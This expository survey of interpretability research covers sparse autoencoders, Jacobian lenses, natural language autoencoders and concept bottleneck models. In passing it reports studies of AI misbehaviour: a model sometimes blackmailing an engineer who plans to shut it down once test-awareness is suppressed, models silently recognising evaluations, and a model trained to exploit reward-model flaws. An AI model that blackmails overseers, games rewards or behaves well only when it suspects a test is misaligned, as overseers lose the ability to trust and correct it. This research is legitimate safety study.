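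They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the dictionary. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1, so it is 1 if the directions are identical and close to 0 for most random pairs.

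When all features were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. One of the three, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest weights across a batch of activations instead of for each activation separately, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, although explained variance was about 0.71. They found mostly the common features, because missing a rare one hardly affects the average error.

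The artificial data had only one correct dictionary, so the argument that several dictionaries can each be useful doesn't apply. A fairer objection is that the artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. But TopK also did best, and the other designs did much worse, on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

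Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores for SAEs depend on learning good directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, along with versions that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's did. In a third, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The results for BatchTopK were:

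| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column shows how well one feature can detect a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would give 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing a few features can switch one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Descriptions of features scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with its decoder near its random starting values.

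The paper's abstract overstates the result by describing the partly random versions as matching trained SAEs. The 0.69 for detection and the 0.73 for editing come from different versions, and no version matches the trained SAE on every measure. In tests on three layers from two models, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better detection in 21 and better editing in 20, though the improvement was often surprisingly small.

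The second row of the table is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still learn a lot, because it can have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 to such a feature, the editing score was still 0.68.

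Neither reply to the random-weight test works well here. The network itself is trained, so even a poor dictionary can pick up complex features. One partly random SAE had a feature labeled as words expressing kindness. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the partly random versions and report how far the new design beats them.

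### The same training with a different seed

An SAE's starting weights are random and depend on a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired up the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

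On this test, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them in Pythia 160M. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had good labels, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose label scored 0.87 out of 1. So a good label doesn't guarantee that the same feature would turn up in another run.

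In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked how much the missing features matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

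Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less than removing stable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many descriptions still scored well. Stability can thus reveal a difference between trained and random networks that the description scores in the random-weight test did not show.

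More training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% with up to 10 billion tokens of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features closely matched the larger run after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run.

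The design of the SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2:

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active features. Both HierarchicalTopK and JumpReLU are more stable than TopK, which supports the reply that newer designs depend less on the seed. But ReLU, the oldest design, is the most stable and has the worst reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable and explained nearly as much variance as usual, but this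 method requires training several SAEs first.

These improvements only make an SAE's features more consistent across seeds. An SAE that merged the network's separate features for "red" and "triangle" in every run would be perfectly stable but still incorrect. TopK was the least stable design here, but it was the best at recovering the known features in the artificial data.

### Planes and curves

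Two SAEs trained from different seeds can find the same part of the activation space and still learn features that don't match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs filled much the same region, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region of the stable features. They also built artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

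The days of the week, which some models place on a circle, show how this can happen. The directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are enough to rebuild every day, because any point in the plane is a sum of two of them with weights that aren't negative. The three opposite directions work just as well:

| Dictionary | Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78) |
|---|---|
| Original directions | 1.07 × (1, 0) + 0.90 × (−0.5, 0.87) |
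| Opposite directions | 1.07 × (0.5, 0.87) + 0.17 × (0.5, −0.87) |

The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one dictionary and a direction in the other is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs would be counted as having no features in common, although both describe the plane perfectly. Paulo and Belrose suggested that SAEs trained from different seeds might linearize nonlinear features differently.

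An SAE with enough features could give each day of the week its own direction. These features would have clear labels and might well be stable, but someone who read them one at a time would not learn that the days form a circle. For a continuous curve, such as the one that tracks the number of characters in a line, even this solution is partly arbitrary. The SAE has to cover the curve with a limited number of directions, each active over one stretch, and the network may have no boundaries between those stretches.

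### Dictionaries of different sizes

If SAEs found the network's own units, a larger dictionary would add the features the smaller one lacked and keep the rest unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that lowers the reconstruction error adds new information, while one that raises it duplicates information the smaller SAE already covered.

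Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 features, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. One of the unmatched features responded to the phrase "make sure". But some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in smaller ones at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

To see whether such features could be split, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large one. The second SAE had only 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

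This shows that many features can be split into meaningful parts, but not that the network represents Einstein by combining these parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the remaining 45% may be specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several SAE sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise call an SAE's features a useful way to divide the activation space. On this view, SAEs trained with different seeds or sizes can find different features and still be useful. But accepting it means giving up on a single complete list of features. Some researchers had hoped to use such a list to check that a model would never lie, but a feature for lying that is missing from one SAE might appear in another.

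### A feature that misses "short"

Splitting broad features into narrower ones, as with base64, can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and an investigator can use them together.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could detect its first letter from the activations. A different feature, which responded to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

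Chanin and colleagues found that the direction of the "short" feature contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Its similarity to the probe's direction was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much. Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The network had represented the first letter of "short", so the exception came from the SAE.

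In a small simulation, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one of them occurred only if another did, the SAE absorbed part of the more general feature into the more specific one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when two features always occur together, no method trained only to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

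Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAEs' size or sparsity did not solve it. A feature labelled "deception" and used as an alarm could fail to fire in some cases where it should, as happened with "short".

### The texts behind a label

Neurons are part of the network, so they don't depend on an SAE's seed or size. But their labels still depend on the texts researchers use to find them. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT. The sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme changed when the researchers used a different dataset.

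Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to anything that settles a contest. Its strongest examples would be about winning goals in sports reports and about verdicts in court reports. A label based on either set of examples would work well on new text from the same source and fail on text from the other.

With SAEs, the choice of data affects the dictionary as well as the labels. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on equal numbers of activations, chosen either at random or to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out selection, which tended to pick unusually long activation vectors, gave better scores for feature descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but random selection gave better reconstruction. A researcher could therefore raise an SAE's interpretability score by changing the training data, without learning anything more about the network.

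In a November 2026 post, testingthewaters raised the same kind of objection to Goodfire's neuron studies and suggested repeating the tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on developers' system prompts. testingthewaters also proposed that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post contains no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence for clean neurons but doesn't show that the labels fail.

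## Can activations be translated into words?

To label a neuron or an SAE feature, researchers have to study many texts that activate it. Other methods turn a single activation directly into words.

### The logit lens

The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores, or logits. It works well in the last few layers, because the remaining layers change the stream very little. In early layers it often produces meaningless words, because it relies on every layer representing a concept along the same direction as the output does.

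Suppose the unembedding has the direction (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web", and the activation at an early layer is (1, 2). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "web" a score of 2, so its top word is "web". But if the later layers add twice the second number to the first, the final vector is (5, 2) and the model outputs "spider".

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues corrects for the average effect of the later layers. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, one for each pair of a number in the final vector and a number in the earlier vector. In the example, the rows of the table are (1, 2) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the activation (1, 2) are 5 and 2, so the J-lens outputs "spider".

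In a real model the gradients differ from prompt to prompt, so the J-lens averages them:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h(t)

scores = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here h(t) is the residual stream at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. W_U is the unembedding, "norm" is the rescaling the model usually applies before the unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

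Averaging across many prompts removes effects specific to one context. A "spider" direction might make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "bite" more likely in a medical text, but its most consistent effect should be on the word "spider". The J-lens therefore describes an activation by the words it tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

An earlier alternative, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps before it. The J-lens is also limited, because its words are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and it shows only the next token in the last few layers.

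### A question with a hidden step

A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the animal before it can recall the number. When Gurnee and colleagues gave this prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

They then tested whether the model used this hidden step. The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. They calculated how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. They left the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

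On 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the direction for "8".

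The steps of longer calculations also appeared in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 highest, then 42 at a later layer, and 49 only in the final layers. In a rhyming couplet, the J-lens showed "fight" before Sonnet 4.5 had begun the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" in the activations changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

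### A small part of each activation

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of them could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with nonnegative weights. They split a concept's vector into the part closest to the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

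Two experiments compared the two parts. In the first, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. A swap counted as a success if the replacement was among the model's top five answers. In the second, the model answered two-step questions, and a swap counted as a success if the expected new answer was the model's top answer. For these questions, the J-space part held about 10 to 15% of the variance of the hidden step's vector.

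| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space. The results for naming an item partly follow from the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. The results for two-step questions are stronger evidence, because the definition of the "spider" direction doesn't guarantee that swapping it for "ant" will produce a 6. The researchers also scaled all the changes in the naming experiment to the same size, so it measures how effective each part is at equal strength, not how much each contributes in an unaltered model.

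Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the J-lens, like a probe, can show a concept that the model isn't using for its task.

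Gurnee and colleagues also examined a safety test in which the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens, suggesting that the model represented the situation as a test. The model did not resort to blackmail in the original test, but sometimes did after the researchers suppressed these representations. If the suppression worked as intended, the model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

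### An outside review and a partial replication

The paper compares the J-space to a global workspace. In one theory of the brain, this workspace makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts Anthropic invited to comment. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but point out that the J-space largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace.

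Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. Nanda expects the method to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

Nanda is less convinced by the blackmail result. Suppressing "fake" and "fictional" may only stop the model from writing those words, and a model that has just written that a scenario is fake may act differently from one that hasn't. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model avoided blackmail even when it did not mention a test. A useful control would block the words in the output without changing the hidden layers. If blackmail rose by the same amount, the original result would be weak evidence about what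 the model represented.

With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated several of the experiments on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
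| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. The result for two-step questions is more awkward, because the hidden step was supposed to matter before the answer did. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that some pairs, such as France and Paris, have related directions, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

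The J-lens is also limited to concepts that a single token can express. If a model splits numbers into digits, for example, the J-lens has no direction for twenty-two. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases, so its tokens give examples of concepts the J-lens might miss in other models. Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared after ambiguous sentences. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise puns and poems, though ablating them had little effect.

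### Other models and newer lenses

The J-lens did less well in an independent test on GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in the small version and in 22 of 23 in the medium one. More data and different settings did not change this overall result. GPT-2 is an unusual case because the logit lens already works well on it. Recovering the next token also doesn't test whether a lens reveals hidden steps. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, and that result is harder to discount because the J-lens's average includes later tokens to capture words the model has yet to say.

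In *J-space, open models*, Elie tested how long a small change to an activation keeps affecting the output. If the middle layers keep concepts available for later use, changes there should have the most lasting effects. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of changing one middle layer barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens later. But in texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect at 96 tokens was 26% of the effect at 12 tokens in a Qwen model, compared with 56% in the short texts. Changes in the earliest layers had the most lasting effects. Elie also found that the J-lens changes with the texts used to calculate it. Elie is not a specialist and had an AI agent run most of the experiments, so the results are best treated as preliminary.

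Researchers have modified the J-lens to reduce noise. *R-lens* changes how gradients pass back through the model, which gives clearer words in early layers. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, adopts this change. It also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Anthropic reports that the J++ lens reveals hidden steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It also filters out spurious words afterwards, so its lists can be cleaner without being more accurate.

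### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A list of words leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. For example, "fake" might refer to the whole scenario or to one document in it. A language model can be trained to describe activations in full sentences instead.

In December 2025 Karvonen and colleagues introduced the term activation oracle for a language model that answers questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input in place of a token's usual starting vector, then ask something like "What language is this text in?" To train the oracle, they need activations from texts where they already know the answer, which limits what the training can cover. If a prompt told an assistant to discuss quantum mechanics, for instance, they can ask the oracle about the topic of the assistant's next reply.

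Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about 10%. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers. One produced an unrelated explanation of why a brand name was memorable when asked about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks. A question can also suggest its own answer. If researchers ask whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may output "yes" because that answer is plausible, not because the activation contains that information.

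### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. This is also what an SAE does, except that text takes the place of a list of feature weights.

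The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because choosing one word instead of another is not a gradual change and has no gradient. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.7) from "a poem about a rabbit", an error of 0.01. It produces (0.8, 0.6) from "a recipe for carrots", an error of 0.08. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the first description.

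The reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. To encourage readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries generated by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary is a guess at what a language model would be representing at the end of a passage. A penalty then limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its earlier style. Without the initial training, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

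The two parts could still develop a private code, in which ordinary words carry hidden information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

### Are the descriptions informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to measure how informative the descriptions were. In each task, they knew something an activation should contain and checked whether it could be recovered from the description. Scores improved during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. The score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification task, so it had most of its ability before reinforcement learning began. A language model that could read the original text would probably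 do well on all five tasks, so they don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond what is in the text.

Researchers can test whether a description matches something the model uses by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes to match. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

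That vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence because the edit did not name the new answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

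NLAs have also led to findings that researchers could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

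### Unspoken suspicions and hidden motives

Safety testers want to know whether a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of cases in a coding test for destructive actions, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

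The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them mentioned an evaluation, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be counted, so the comparison with ordinary conversations is more informative than the percentages alone. The measure moved as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from recognising a test, and it stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. But in the blackmail test it missed suspicions that the model had stated openly.

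The researchers also tested whether NLAs help to find a model's hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This training, which included documents about a fictional Oxford study of the flaws, gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the common cause of these habits.

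Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA. The NLA helped them connect the habits to a common cause, but they did not find significantly more habits. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

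The NLA's training text did not include the Oxford documents, but the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the study. Its descriptions might therefore partly reflect its own knowledge instead of the activation. Researchers could test this by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned reward-model flaws, those words would come from the verbalizer. An auditor might still find them useful, but they would not be a faithful reading of the activation.

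### Fluent descriptions can be wrong

In the rabbit couplet, the NLA claimed that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". It did not. Such errors are common, and specific claims are the least reliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) gives the rates for Opus 4.6 and adds measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model:

| NLA | Claims judged true of the text |
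|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, claims about themes | 64% |
| Opus 4.6, claims about named people or things | 28% |
| Opus 4.6, claims about details | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual training | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first trained on false summaries | 0.7% |

Different AI judges scored the two models, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The last two rows are directly comparable, and they show that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true. For the last row, the researchers told Claude to write false summaries for the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then raised explained variance to 0.68, close to the usual NLA's 0.70, while nearly every claim stayed false. In the usual NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

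One likely reason is that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction. Even the false summaries usually included the correct last token. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that token, reached an explained variance of 0.67. False statements may also follow a pattern. If the verbalizer always wrote "Portuguese fishing" for texts about textile art, the reconstructor could learn to associate that phrase with textile art.

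Training removes some useless content. When every summary in the first stage ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can remain because it helps the reconstructor. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and nobody has shown that the results hold for larger models.

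The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can make inferences that the original model did not. It might write that the model suspects it is being tested when the activation encodes only "exam question". The J-lens is less prone to this because it applies the same calculation to every activation and can't make up an explanation. Its words can still be wrong, though, and readers may connect them wrongly.

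### Checking a description

Claims about the text are easy to check against it. For other claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest looking at the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because true claims recur more often than false ones. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the results were too noisy for judging any single claim.

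Both checks were tested on claims about the text and may not work as well for claims about the model's reasoning. A verbalizer that tends to mistake exam questions for safety tests may repeat the mistake at every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it by another method. When Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's wrong answer of 492 and reported the correct 491, the NLA's description suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. The researchers then traced the contributions of its features and found that the model had relied more on its own earlier result than on the calculator's.

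*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes adding a reward for factual accuracy during training and reports that the descriptions become more truthful while keeping the information needed for reconstruction. A fact-checker can check a claim about a king or a white jacket against the text, but not a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, so a verbalizer could learn to describe the text accurately and still be wrong about the model.

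## Can a network be built to decide through named concepts?

The methods so far try to explain a network after training has determined what its hidden layers represent. Developers can instead choose the concepts before training. A concept bottleneck model turns an input into one score for each named concept, then makes its decision from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might score "red wings" and "crest" before identifying the species.

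### From a picture to concepts to a decision

In 2009, researchers built models that recognized faces and animals through named concepts, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) by resizing one hidden layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, then training those neurons to match concept labels that people supplied.

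Suppose the part of the model that makes the decision computes

cardinal = 3 × red wings + 2 × crest

scarlet tanager = 3 × black wings

and the photograph shows a cardinal in deep shade, so that its red wings look black:

| | Model's scores | After a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.2 | 1 |
| Black wings | 0.8 | 0 |
| Crest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total for cardinal | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Total for scarlet tanager | 2.4 | 0 |

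The model answers "scarlet tanager". A person who knows neither species can still see that the wings are red and correct the two wing scores, which changes the answer to "cardinal". CAVs can also turn a finished network into a model of this kind. The network's scores along several CAVs then serve as the concept layer.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the decision part learns from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished concept part produces, including its mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise

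loss = error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary network.

### Birds and knees

One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 112 concepts.

| Training | Typical error in the X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
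|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% wrong, so the concepts could be read more accurately from a network trained on them than from one probed for them afterwards. The bottleneck also helped when the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background during training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint model.

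To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the correct labels. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, because its decision part had learned from correct concepts. But in a joint model with a very small λ, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

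These corrections were perfect, which a real expert's would not be. The bird results are also optimistic because the researchers used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, the rest were given that label too.

### Information in the decimals

The main objection to these models is that a concept score can contain information unrelated to the concept. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the model always gives "red wings" a score of 0.62 for one and 0.68 for the other. Both scores count as "yes", so the model's accuracy on this concept is perfect. But the decision part can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.65, which has nothing to do with redness. Researchers call this leakage. It misleads anyone who reads the score as an explanation, and correcting the score to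 1 erases the information that separated the species.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues detected leakage by training X-ray models with only one concept each. For comparison, they predicted the X-ray grades from the correct value of that concept alone, with errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had to predict the concept themselves and should have done no better, but their errors were between 0.44 and 0.50. Their single concept score must therefore have carried other information about the grade. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the comparison.

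But separate training does not remove the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a collection without any fours or fives, so the correct label for both was always "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to decide from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, although the correct labels would have allowed only 50%.

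The concept part was not trained on the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward hiding extra information in the scores. The information still got through because a concept score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". For example, a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a slightly higher score for the concept "4", even if both scores are close to zero.

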